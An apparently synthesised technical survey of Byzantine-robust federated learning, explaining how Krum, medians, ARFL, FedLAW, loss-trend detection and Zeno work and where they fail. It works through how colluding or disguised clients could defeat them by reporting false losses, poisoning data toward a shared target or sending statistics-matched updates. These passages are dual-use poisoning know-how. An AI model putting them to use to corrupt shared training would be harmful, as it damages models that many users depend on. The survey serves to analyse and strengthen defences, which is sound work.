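# How colluding and disguised clients defeat loss-based and distance-based defences in federated learning

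## What do loss-based and distance-based defences assume about corrupted clients?

Federated learning is a method for training one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. A server holds the shared model and sends copies to many clients, which may be phones, sensors or hospitals. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns it, and the server merges the returned models. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and intended it for data such as phone photos and typed text.

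Because of this privacy, the server cannot inspect the data behind a client's update. A client is corrupted if its data, its update or the loss it reports is wrong, whether by fault or by intent. The cause may be mislabelled examples, broken hardware or a hostile owner, but in every case the server receives a long list of numbers. Two families of defence try to find such clients from the limited information the server has. Loss-based defences give less weight to clients with high loss, which measures how badly a model's predictions fit a set of examples. Distance-based defences remove or discount updates that lie far from the others. Both can work only if corruption detectably changes the loss or distance they rely on.

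### One round, and why averaging fails

At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$, a vector that has some 1.7 million entries in one of the small digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained. Client $k$ makes one or more passes of stochastic gradient descent over its $n_k$ examples, which means that it repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss. It ends up with its own version $w_{t+1}^k$ and sends that back. The server then averages, with more weight for clients that have more data:

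$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k},\qquad n=\sum_{k\in S_t}n_k.$$

This is federated averaging, or FedAvg. The client update is the change that client $k$ proposes, $\Delta_k=w_{t+1}^k-w_t$, so the formula can also be written as $w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$. An aggregation rule is any formula that combines client updates into one change to the shared model.

McMahan and colleagues wanted to train in few rounds because phones have slow uplinks. On evenly shuffled digit images, one network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds, compared with 626 rounds when clients took a single gradient step per round. They left clients that "send corrupted updates" outside the scope of the work. The server also trusts each client's reported dataset size, $n_k$. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*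 that a client can gain extra weight by claiming a larger dataset than it has.

Breaking an average takes very little, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Suppose the server combines $n$ vectors linearly, $F=\sum_i\lambda_iV_i$, with no $\lambda_i$ equal to zero, and client $n$ wants the result to be some vector $U$ of its own choosing. It sends

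$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}V_i,$$

every honest contribution cancels, and $F=U$. So no linear rule tolerates even one such client. With ten equally weighted clients, nine of which send the value 1 for some parameter, a tenth that wants the average to be −1 sends −19.

Exact cancellation requires knowing the other nine updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker does. A client without that knowledge can still dominate the average by sending a very large update, and a hardware fault can produce one by accident. Setting $\lambda_n$ to zero would solve the problem, but the server would have to know which client is corrupted. That looks easy in the example because −19 is far from the nine 1s, and distance-based rules are based on this observation.

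### Corrupted data, manipulated updates, collusion and disguise

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) classifies corruption by what an attacker must control. In data poisoning, the client alters its training examples, either once at the start or again in each round, and then trains as instructed. Shi and colleagues list flipped labels, added noise and a small trigger patch stamped on images as common types. In update poisoning, the client replaces the training step and can reverse the sign of an honest update, magnify it, or send random numbers instead. Update poisoning includes data poisoning as a special case, because a client that can send anything can also send the result of training on bad data.

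A client that may send the server anything at all is a Byzantine client, after a puzzle in distributed computing about generals who must agree on an attack. The word describes a worst case and implies nothing about motive: Blanchard and colleagues, in the conference version *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), name software bugs, network asynchrony and biases in local datasets as causes alongside attackers. (Pillutla and colleagues use it more narrowly, for clients that also break the protocol by which the server adds updates up.)

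Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs, such as images containing a trigger, and leaves accuracy on other inputs intact. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) stress in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that this selectiveness makes backdoors stealthy. This is a particular problem for loss-based defences, because a model that errs only when the trigger is present has a normal loss on everything else.

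Collusion means that corrupted clients share information or a plan when they choose what to send. A single attacker can arrange this, as in the Sybil attacks that Raj P V and colleagues describe, where one attacker creates many client identities that share a plan from the outset. Corruption is disguised when the loss or update that reaches the server is within the range that honest clients produce.

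Collusion and disguise can occur separately. Twenty Sybil clients that all send the same huge vector are colluding without disguise. A lone client that shifts its update slightly in a harmful direction is disguised but not colluding. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) warned in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that moderate values from a small number of machines are hard to detect and can still do significant damage. Clients can also combine collusion and disguise, for instance by splitting a backdoor trigger into pieces and each planting one.

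### Distance-based rules

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the updates in one round and $f$ the number of corrupted clients the server is meant to withstand. Blanchard and colleagues show that choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others withstands one Byzantine client but fails against two. One of the two sends a vector so remote that it drags the mean of all updates far from the honest ones. The other sends a vector at that displaced mean, and the server picks it because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances.

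Krum, their own rule, leaves the remote vectors out of the count. Each update gets a score from its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours $\mathcal N_i$ only,

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2,$$

and the server adopts the single update with the lowest score. An outlier can no longer help an accomplice, because it is nobody's near neighbour. The rule requires $2f+2<n$, which ensures that even a corrupted update has honest updates among the neighbours that determine its score. Formulas in later papers can differ by one: *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), for example, discards the $f$ farthest vectors where the original discards $f+1$.

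Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, a set $S_m^\star$, and so wastes less honest work:

$$F_m(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac1m\sum_{i\in S_m^\star}x_i.$$

Blanchard and colleagues analysed a slower version, which picks one update, removes it and scores the rest again. They left the one-pass formula above as an open problem. Practitioners came to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum anyway, and the first proof that it is robust came from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their measure of robustness is

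$$\kappa^\star(F)=\sup\frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2},$$

where the supremum runs over all possible updates and over every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones, and $\bar x_S$ is the mean of that set. The denominator measures the honest spread, the variation among honest clients' updates in one round. For 20 clients, 4 of them corrupted, and $m=16$, their bounds put $\kappa^\star$ between about 1.3 and 4.4, and no rule whatever can get below one third.

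"Robust" here means only that the error is at most a multiple of the spread among honest clients, so the error can still be large when they disagree widely. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum depends on the same spread, but has a stricter condition. It holds only where the true gradient is longer than $\eta(n,f)$ times the typical deviation of an honest client's estimate, and $\eta$ is about 9.5 when 4 of 20 clients are corrupted. They concede that where the gradient is small, as it is near a minimum, corrupted clients can use the noise in honest estimates to bias the server's choice.

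Yin and colleagues treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes, for parameter $k$, the middle one of the $n$ values that the clients propose:

$$g_k=\operatorname{med}\{x_{1,k},\dots,x_{n,k}\}.$$

The trimmed mean deletes the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the remaining set $U_k$:

$$g_k=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{x\in U_k}x.$$

In both cases an extreme value counts as one more vote on its side of the middle, and its size stops mattering. The geometric median keeps the vectors whole. It is the point

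$$z^\star=\arg\min_z\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\lVert z-x_i\rVert,$$

with $\alpha_i$ the weight of client $i$. Squared distances would give back the weighted mean. With plain distances each client pulls on $z$ with the constant force $\alpha_i$, however far away it is, and so the result stays bounded as long as corrupted clients hold less than half of the total weight. Pillutla and colleagues compute it from a few weighted sums, at about three times the communication cost of averaging. That matters for systems with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only sums, because Krum needs every individual update in the clear.

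Shi and colleagues classify the medians and the trimmed mean separately, as statistics-based defences. They belong with Krum here because they also discount whatever lies far from the rest.

This toy example compares the rules on a single parameter. Four honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, which average 1.0. A fifth, corrupted client aims to lower the result.

| Rule | Fifth client sends −19 | Fifth client sends 0.7 |
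|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.00 | 0.94 |
| Krum, $f=1$ | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Multi-Krum, $f=1$, $m=4$ | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Median (here also the geometric median) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta=1/5$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

When the corrupted client sends −19, every rule except the mean works. When it sends 0.7, a value that an honest client also sent, the plain mean comes closest to 1.0. An example with five numbers can't prove anything about neural networks, but in this one the corrupted client does no worse against the median or the trimmed mean by sending an ordinary-looking value, and it does better against Krum.

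### Loss-based rules

Loss-based rules come in two kinds, depending on who computes the loss. In one kind, each client evaluates the model on its own data and reports the loss to the server. *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach in its auto-weighting method, ARFL, which lowers the weight of clients whose loss is well above that of the few clients with the lowest losses. The server needs no data of its own, but it relies on clients to report their losses truthfully.

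Alternatively, the server keeps a small clean dataset, called a root dataset, and measures the loss itself. Zeno, one of the rules in Shi and colleagues' survey, scores each update by its estimated effect on the loss over such a dataset and by its size. Jian and Zhang's (2023) course slides, which share the title of the paper they cover, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, describe a cruder variant in which the server discards the updates that most increase the loss on its validation data.

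A client gains nothing by sending a false report under this arrangement. Shi and colleagues rate the approach as much more reliable than the alternatives, but note that it needs a source of clean data. Li and colleagues object that usually nobody can guarantee the credibility of the trusted samples. Their objection has some force, because federated learning is designed so that the server does not hold the data.

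### Honest clients that differ

Honest clients can send different updates because their data distributions differ. This difference in data is called heterogeneity, and papers often call such data "non-IID", meaning that it is not independent and identically distributed across clients. For example, if one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts, their updates point in different directions even though neither client is corrupted.

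McMahan and colleagues simulated an extreme version. They sorted 60,000 images of handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so that most clients saw only two of the ten digits. A common practice since then is the Dirichlet split, after a probability distribution that generates random proportions adding up to one. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) draws a vector of class shares for each client,

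$$q\sim\operatorname{Dir}(\alpha p),$$

where $p$ is the overall mix of classes and $\alpha>0$ sets how similar the clients are. As $\alpha$ grows without limit every client gets the mix $p$; as it approaches zero each client holds a single class.

$\alpha$ is easy to misread because papers define it differently. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) draws from $\operatorname{Dir}(\alpha\cdot\mathbf 1_K)$ for $K$ classes, without the factor $p$, and treats $\alpha=0.5$ as severe heterogeneity. With ten equally common classes, two random examples from the same client share a label with probability 0.25 at this setting, compared with 0.1 if all clients were alike. Under the 2019 convention, the probability at $\alpha=0.5$ is 0.7. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) instead divides each class's examples among the clients, and uses values as low as $\alpha=0.001$.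 A defence tested at $\alpha=0.5$ in one paper may therefore have had a much easier test than a defence tested at $\alpha=0.5$ in another.

### Independence and visibility

Li and colleagues state openly what their method requires of the attackers. Each adversary controls exactly one client and does not collude, and the data distributions of corrupted clients are independent of each other. This is the independence assumption. They also require that a corrupted client have a higher loss than an honest one under the best shared model $h^*$:

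$$\hat{\mathcal L}_{D_{i,c}}(h^*)>\hat{\mathcal L}_{D_{i,b}}(h^*),$$

with $c$ for corrupted data and $b$ for benign. This is the visibility assumption in its loss-based form. The distance-based form is that a corrupted update lies farther from the other updates than honest ones do. Shi and colleagues attribute it to distance-based schemes as a class, which in their account usually presuppose malicious updates that are scattered and deviate from the benign ones, and which perform poorly when an attack changes the parameters only faintly.

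The theorems behind the distance-based rules already cover collusion, because Blanchard et al. and Yin et al. both allow Byzantine clients to know the whole system and collaborate. But the theorems assume a fixed number $f$ of corrupted clients, and Krum requires $f$ as an input. If one attacker can register clients at will, the attacker sets $f$ and the server has to guess it. Both groups' theorems also assume that honest clients draw from one common distribution, which is not true when clients' data are heterogeneous.

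These theorems bound how far corrupted clients can move the result, and the bound scales with the spread of the honest clients' updates. They don't assume that corrupted updates look different from honest ones. A corrupted update that stays within the honest spread can push the model in a harmful direction round after round without contradicting any of the theorems.

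## When can clients gain influence by the loss they report?

The guarantees for Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean concern updates, which the server receives in full. A rule that weights clients by their reported loss relies on a single number that each client computes on data nobody else can see. ARFL, the auto-weighting method of Li and colleagues, is useful for studying what a client can do with that number, because its weights have a closed formula and Li and colleagues state when the method breaks down.

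### How ARFL turns losses into weights

ARFL starts from a learning bound. Give client $i$, which holds $m_i$ examples, a weight $\alpha_i$, with all the weights adding up to one. With high probability, the model's expected loss on the correspondingly weighted mixture of client data is at most the weighted sum of the measured losses, plus a term for the complexity of the model class, plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\sum_i\alpha_i^2/m_i}$. Li and colleagues drop the complexity term because it hardly depends on the weights. The other two terms pull in opposite directions. Moving weight to clients with low losses makes the weighted sum smaller, but a model that relies on a few clients learns from few examples, and the square root grows. ARFL therefore minimises

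$$\sum_{i=1}^N\alpha_i\hat L_i(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}$$

over the parameters $w$ and the weights together, where $\hat L_i(w)$ is the loss of client $i$. The server chooses the constant $\lambda$. A very large $\lambda$ gives every client a weight proportional to its data, which is plain federated averaging. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the client with the lowest loss gets all the weight.

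For fixed parameters the best weights have an exact form. Number the clients from the lowest loss to the highest. Let $M_k$ be the number of examples that the first $k$ clients hold, $\bar L_k$ their average loss, and $p$ the largest $k$ for which $1+M_k(\bar L_k-\hat L_k)/\lambda$ is positive. Then

$$\alpha_i=\frac{m_i}{M_p}\left[1+\frac{M_p(\bar L_p-\hat L_i)}{\lambda}\right]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero. The first $p$ clients serve as a reference group. A client whose loss is below the group's average gets more than its share of the data would earn it, and a client above the average gets less. It gets nothing at all if

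$$\hat L_i\ \ge\ \bar L_p+\frac{\lambda}{M_p}.$$

In their tests with corrupted clients, Li and colleagues set $\lambda=M$ by default, where $M$ is the total number of examples. If every client is in the reference group, the cut-off is then 1.0 above the average loss. For scale, a model that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10\approx2.3$.

Each client the server picks returns its trained model and the loss the model had before training. The server averages the models using its existing weights, then updates the weights. For clients it didn't pick, the server keeps the last loss they reported, because asking every client for a new one each time would require too much communication.

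### Results against clients that act alone

Li and colleagues ran three tasks. The first used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, split evenly among 100 clients. The second used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, with 1,039 clients. The third was predicting the next character in Shakespeare, with 71 speaking roles as clients. Corrupted clients shuffled their labels, replaced all of them with one randomly drawn label ("flipping"), or added noise to their inputs. These are the average test accuracies, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 over five runs.

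| Rule | No corruption | Half shuffled | Half flipped | Half noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 73.59 | 47.00 | 51.75 | 73.61 |
| Geometric median | 71.36 | 40.26 | 40.91 | 73.69 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.03 | 52.32 | 47.96 | 73.49 |
| ARFL | 73.42 | 69.66 | 70.25 | 73.29 |

The noise harmed none of the rules, so that column is of little use for comparing them. ARFL has a large advantage with shuffled and flipped labels. Corrupting half the clients is an unfair test of Multi-Krum and the geometric median, whose guarantees cover only a corrupted minority, but ARFL also leads when 30% of clients flip their labels, with 71.78% against 65.01% for plain averaging and less for the other two.

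ARFL's dependence on $\lambda$ is a weakness. Li and colleagues used $\lambda=10{,}000M$ for clean data, which makes ARFL almost identical to plain averaging, and $\lambda=M$ for corrupted data. The operator of a real server wouldn't know which kind of data the clients had. In a trial with ten clients, three of which had shuffled data, accuracy peaked at $\lambda=M$. A much smaller value gave all the weight to one honest client, and a much larger one let the corrupted clients influence the model again. Even at the best setting, the corrupted clients' weights took about 350 rounds to reach zero.

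On FEMNIST, ARFL still exceeded 79% accuracy with 70% of the clients corrupted, compared with 82% on clean data. This result depends on the corrupted clients disagreeing with one another. If about 727 flipped clients each draw one of 62 labels at random, about a dozen draw any given label. No model can fit them all, so their losses stay high, and the honest clients are the largest group whose labels agree.

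### Corruption towards a shared target

Straight after that result, Li and colleagues concede that ARFL cannot handle such a high corruption rate if several clients bias their data towards the same distribution. They report no accuracies for this case. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) lists the same assumption, that attackers do not collude, among the common limitations of the defences it discusses.

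Suppose the colluding clients all label everything as "cat". Their updates point the same way and pull the shared model towards that answer. As the model moves, their loss falls, because "cat" matches the labels in their data. The honest clients' loss rises, which raises the average loss $\bar L_p$ and the cut-off. Colluders who would have been above the old cut-off are now below the new one, so the formula gives them more weight and their updates pull the model harder in the next round.

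Li and colleagues argue against this outcome. A model that fits the corrupted minority fits the majority badly, so the objective should be higher there than at its minimum, and minimising it should lead away from such a model. Whether that holds depends on numbers they don't give, as some arithmetic that is not in their paper shows. If all the weight goes to one group that holds $M_G$ examples and has loss $\ell$, the objective equals $\ell+\lambda/(2M_G)$. At $\lambda=M$, with colluders holding 40% of the data and no model that fits both groups, the objective is the honest clients' loss plus 0.83 if the model fits them, and the colluders' loss plus 1.25 if it fits the colluders. "Always cat" is easy to learn, so the colluders' loss can get close to zero. Fitting the colluders then gives the lower objective whenever the honest clients' loss cannot get below about 0.42. This threshold is 0.95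 if colluders hold 30% of the data, and zero if they hold half.

This shows that the objective does not inherently favour honest clients, but it does not prove that the attack would succeed. ARFL updates the parameters and the weights in turn, which is guaranteed only to reach some critical point of the objective, and an honest majority has more influence at the start. The learning bound behind the objective applies to the mixture of data that the weights define. If the weights concentrate on the colluders, the bound still holds, but it describes performance on the colluders' data.

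### False reports

A client can also report a false loss instead of making the model fit its data. Li and colleagues admit that clients who send "extremely small fake losses" would receive high weights and dominate the training. They do not say how much weight a given false loss would receive, but it can be calculated from the formula.

The following example is worked out here from the formula and does not come from the paper. Ten clients hold 100 examples each, the server picks all of them, and $\lambda$ is 1,000, so that $\lambda=M$ as in the default setting. Three clients report a loss of zero. Early in training on ten classes, the seven honest clients report 2.3. The average is 1.61, and each liar gets

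$$\alpha=\frac{100}{1000}\left[1+\frac{1000\,(1.61-0)}{1000}\right]=0.261.$$

Each honest client gets a weight of $0.1\times(1+1.61-2.3)=0.031$. The three lying clients together hold about 78% of the weight, although they have only 30% of the data. Later, when the honest loss has fallen to 0.5, the same lie gives them about 40%. If the server had chosen a $\lambda$ of 150 or less, they would hold all the weight even then.

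More generally, if liars own a share $r$ of the data and report zero while honest clients report $\ell$, the liars' total weight is

$$r+r(1-r)\,\frac{\ell M}{\lambda}$$

as long as the honest clients stay below the cut-off. Once $\lambda\le rM\ell$, the liars have everything. At the default $\lambda=M$ this happens at the start of ten-class training if liars own about 44% of the data. With the 62 classes of FEMNIST, where guessing costs a loss of 4.1, about a quarter is enough.

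A client can gain influence by misreporting its loss without colluding with others. If one of ten clients falsely reports a loss of zero when the honest loss is 2.3, it gets 31% of the weight, about three times its fair share. If three clients do this, each gets 2.6 times its fair share. Adding more liars increases their combined weight but reduces each one's gain, because every false zero lowers the average loss that the server compares them with. The extra weight does damage only by amplifying whatever harmful update the client sends with the false loss.

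The timing of reports also helps a client that lies about its loss. ARFL collects a loss from every client before training begins, when honest losses are highest and a false report of zero gains the most influence. The server also keeps old reports, so an honest client that has not been selected recently still has a loss from an earlier, worse model. On FEMNIST, the server selected 32 of the 1,039 clients per round, so clients waited more than 30 rounds on average to update their losses.

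The formula also limits what clients can gain by slightly understating their loss. If the three clients in the example report 0.4 when honest clients report 0.5, they get 32% of the weight, only slightly more than their fair share. A server that could reject implausibly low reports would therefore remove most of the benefit of lying, at least at this value of $\lambda$.

### Rules that reward a high loss

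In some other federated learning methods, a client can gain influence by overstating its loss rather than understating it. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) explains that the server usually selects participants using values that each client computes from local information. It warns that selection "opens a new vulnerability", because malicious clients can change their behaviour or their data to look more attractive. One fairness method in the survey, q-FFL, gives larger weights to clients with large errors so that the model does not neglect them. A client that exaggerates its loss would gain weight under q-FFL, while ARFL would exclude it for the same report.

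*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) uses reported losses to select clients and to check the shared model. The server asks a group of clients for their losses and selects those with the highest losses to train, which can speed up convergence. It also averages the reported losses to estimate how good the shared model is. If the average exceeds the previous round's by more than a set factor, the server discards the model and returns to the last approved checkpoint.

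An inflated report therefore makes a client more likely to train. It can also trigger a rollback, because an average of losses is as easy to move as an average of updates. If nine clients truthfully report 0.5 and a tenth reports 10, the average is 1.45, nearly three times the true value, and the server may throw away a good model. Low reports can hide damage instead: if a bad update doubles everyone's loss from 0.5 to 1.0 and four of ten clients report zero, the average rises only to 0.6. A single client cannot claim a high loss to get picked and a low loss to hide damage in the same round, but colluders can split these tasks between them. (These figures are again illustrative arithmetic, and they consider the two uses of loss without any other safeguard.)

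### Checking the loss against the update

A server that can score updates with its own loss function can avoid this problem by ignoring the losses clients report, as in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025). Other servers can compare each reported loss with the update that comes with it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called FedLAW.

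FedLAW makes two exchanges per round. The clients first send gradients $g_i$, and the server combines them with the current weights $w_i$ into a provisional model. The clients then return their losses $\tilde f_i$ and gradients $\tilde g_i$ at that provisional model, and the server computes a score for each of them:

$$h_i=w_i+ab\,\Big\langle g_i,\sum_j w_j\tilde g_j\Big\rangle-b\tilde f_i,$$

with positive step sizes $a$ and $b$. The middle term is large when the client's gradient points the same way as the weighted consensus. So a low loss still helps, but a client that pushes against the consensus pays for it. The server keeps the highest scores, sets the other weights to zero and caps the rest. To exclude exactly $f$ of $n$ clients it keeps $n-f$ of them and sets the cap at $1/(n-f)$, which forces equal weights on everyone who remains. Like Krum, the method then needs to know $f$. Parsa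 and colleagues also propose to filter out clients whose reported losses are abnormally low, and to limit the length of updates.

The cap removes the worst feature of ARFL, since no client can get more than an equal share of the weight, but it restrains individuals better than coalitions. With 200 clients, 80 of them corrupted, the cap is 1/120. If all 80 reached it, they would hold two thirds of the weight.

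Parsa and colleagues tested under-reporting of loss on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used 200 clients with very uneven data, 40% of them malicious. Each malicious client reversed its honest gradient, added a small random vector, and reported a loss up to one standard deviation below the honest average. The average weight of malicious clients fell from 0.005 to below 0.0001 in every case. Under-reporting delayed this drop from about round 22 to about round 28.

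That is good evidence that the defence works against clients that lie a little about their loss and send almost the exact opposite of an honest update. But an exact opposite is the easiest update for the alignment term to recognise, so the test is much weaker evidence that the defence works against liars whose updates point roughly the right way.

It also leaves out larger lies, on the grounds that a simple outlier test would catch any loss more than 1.5 or 2 standard deviations below the mean. Parsa and colleagues mention two such tests. One uses the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a report and the mean of all reports, and it fails against a large coalition. When 80 of 200 clients send the same false low number, they pull the mean down and inflate the standard deviation, so their reports can never be more than $\sqrt{120/80}\approx1.22$ standard deviations below the mean,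 however low the number is. The other test uses the median absolute deviation and is more robust, but 80 low reports still move the median down to the lowest sixth of the honest ones.

Larger lies matter because the alignment term can end up favouring the corrupted clients. Parsa and colleagues argue that if a lie gains a client extra weight in one round, its misalignment becomes more visible in the next. Their formula gives the opposite result when every honest client sends $g$ and every corrupted one sends $-g$. The consensus is $g$ times the difference between the honest and the corrupted weight, so as the corrupted weight grows towards one half, the consensus shrinks and so does the penalty for opposing it. Past one half, the term starts to penalise honest clients, and the cap alone would let this coalition reach two thirds. The lying clients in the MNIST test never got near one half,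 so the risk is hypothetical, but neither the test nor the argument rules it out.

The theoretical guarantee is also weaker when clients may report false losses. Parsa and colleagues bound the distance between the combined update and the honest mean. When reports are truthful, the bound depends partly on the spread of honest losses, which averaged about 0.04 in their MNIST runs. When reports may be false, they have to add $f/(n-f)$ times the average honest loss to that spread. With 80 corrupted clients out of 200 and an average honest loss of 1, the total is about 0.71, which alone puts the bound above 10 if the step size $a$ is 1 or less. The model is guaranteed to move in a useful direction only where the norm of the honest mean gradient is larger than the bound.

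The remaining claim is that an attacker has no good option, because an update that opposes the honest direction is easy to detect and one that follows it is too weak to do much harm. Parsa and colleagues tested an attack of the latter type, "A Little Is Enough" (LIE), which derives its updates from the statistics of honest ones. FedLAW performed about as well as the best defences against it on CIFAR-10, but the results were very different on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, at the milder of two levels of heterogeneity and with truthfully reported losses.

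| Malicious clients | Reversed gradients: FedLAW | Reversed gradients: plain averaging | LIE: FedLAW | LIE: plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42.51 | 37.56 | 40.94 | 43.08 |
| 20% | 41.39 | 31.46 | 36.86 | 40.85 |
| 30% | 40.05 | 1.00 | 20.33 | 28.25 |
| 40% | 38.02 | 1.00 | 7.51 | 9.01 |

FedLAW almost neutralises reversed gradients, which reduce plain averaging to chance accuracy. Against LIE it fails badly, doing worse than no defence at every level. Updates that agree with the honest direction can therefore do great harm, and a defence that relies on direction misses them. Parsa and colleagues did not combine LIE with false losses, but an attacker would have strong reason to. LIE keeps the alignment penalty close to zero, so even a slightly false loss could decide which clients are included.

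### Watching how reported losses change

Another reply looks at each client's reports over time. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, compute the relative change between a client's reports $\ell_i$ in consecutive rounds,

$$\Delta_i^{(t)}=\frac{\bigl|\ell_i^{(t)}-\ell_i^{(t-1)}\bigr|}{\ell_i^{(t-1)}+\epsilon},$$

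where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if the change exceeds an upper threshold, which may indicate manipulation. It also flags a client if the change is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, which may mean that the client isn't really training. A flagged client keeps a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds and then recovers if it causes no further alarm. All other clients count equally, so a low report earns no bonus here, and the liars of the ARFL example would gain nothing over honest clients.

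Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on MNIST for 20 rounds with five clients, one of them malicious. Final accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.41 for plain averaging. The comparison is hard to interpret because they describe the attack as altering the reported loss rather than directly modifying gradients. Plain averaging does not use reported losses, so a false report alone could not have lowered its accuracy. Something else must have, perhaps a harmful update from the same client, but they do not explain what.

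A client that misreports its loss consistently would defeat the detector. If it always reports half its true loss, the numerator and denominator of the relative change both halve, so the relative change stays practically the same. A client that reports a constant value below the level at which the server stops checking for stagnation also escapes detection, provided it does so from the first round. A client that poisons only its update can report its true loss on clean data, which follows the same trend as other clients' losses, so the server gives the poisoned update full weight.

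Malicious clients don't need to coordinate the losses they report, because the server compares each client only with its own past. Three malicious clients out of five could each report a smooth series of losses and together hold 60% of the weight. They could also get honest clients flagged by sending an update that damages the shared model in one round. Honest clients would then report a jump in loss in the next round, while the attackers kept reporting smooth losses. If a flag cuts a client's weight to 0.2, a single attacker among four flagged honest clients holds 56% of the total. This scenario is an inference from the rule, and nobody has shown it in an experiment with this detector. Bhaskar and colleagues leave colluding and Sybil attackers to future work.

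## Does it help if the server measures the loss itself?

If the server measures the loss itself on a root dataset, corrupted clients can't mislead it with false loss reports and can do damage only through their updates. But the server needs clean examples that resemble the clients' data. It also has to see every update separately, so it can't use secure aggregation.

### Zeno

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score each client's gradient $u$ by what would happen if the server followed it alone:

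$$\text{score}(u)=f_r(x)-f_r(x-\gamma u)-\rho\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

Here $x$ is the current model, $\gamma$ the learning rate and $f_r$ the average loss on a few clean examples. The first two terms give the fall in loss, and the last penalises large updates, because a small harmful update is easier for honest ones to cancel. The server averages the $m-b$ updates with the highest scores, where $m$ is the number of clients and $b$ is the assumed maximum number of corrupted clients. It draws fresh examples after all the updates have arrived, so attackers can't tailor an update to those examples.

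Zeno's score doesn't compare updates with each other, so the proof requires only one honest client, not a majority. Xie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and four clean images per round. When 12 clients all sent the same reversed gradient, Zeno was the only rule that did not diverge. This is good evidence that Zeno can withstand a corrupted majority, although reversed gradients are again easy to detect.

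The guarantee is weaker than "one honest client" suggests. After many rounds, the average squared length of the gradient is still only known to be below

$$\frac{2(b-q+1)(m-q)}{(m-b)^2}\,V,$$

where $q$ is the actual number of corrupted clients and $V$ bounds the variance of honest gradients. More training does not remove this term. With 20 clients, it is $0.125V$ if four are corrupted and the server discards four. If the server cautiously discards 12 when only four are corrupted, it is $4.5V$.

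For clients with different data, Xie and colleagues assume that the server holds the entire training set, as in volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out the work. Even then, their bound on the squared gradient of the overall loss contains the term $4bG/m$, where $G$ is an upper limit on the expected squared length of an honest gradient. This term reaches $G$ once the server discards a quarter of the clients. The squared gradient can't exceed $G$ anyway, so the bound is then uninformative, though they don't point this out.

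### Leaving one client out

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), whose paper Jian and Zhang's slides cover, proposed two checks that work on top of an existing aggregation rule. For each client, the server computes the new shared model with and without that client's update and compares the two models on a validation set. Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) compares their error rates, and Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) compares their losses. The server then removes the $c$ clients whose updates most increase the error rate or loss, and aggregates the rest. Like Krum, the method needs an upper limit $c$ on the number of corrupted clients.

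The tests of both checks used MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them corrupted, and 100 validation images. The attackers knew only the data and models on their own clients. They chose updates to push the shared model away from the direction it would have taken without an attack, under a particular aggregation rule. The table gives the error rate of a simple linear classifier on the test images.

| Rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no check | ERR | LFR | Both checks |
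|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
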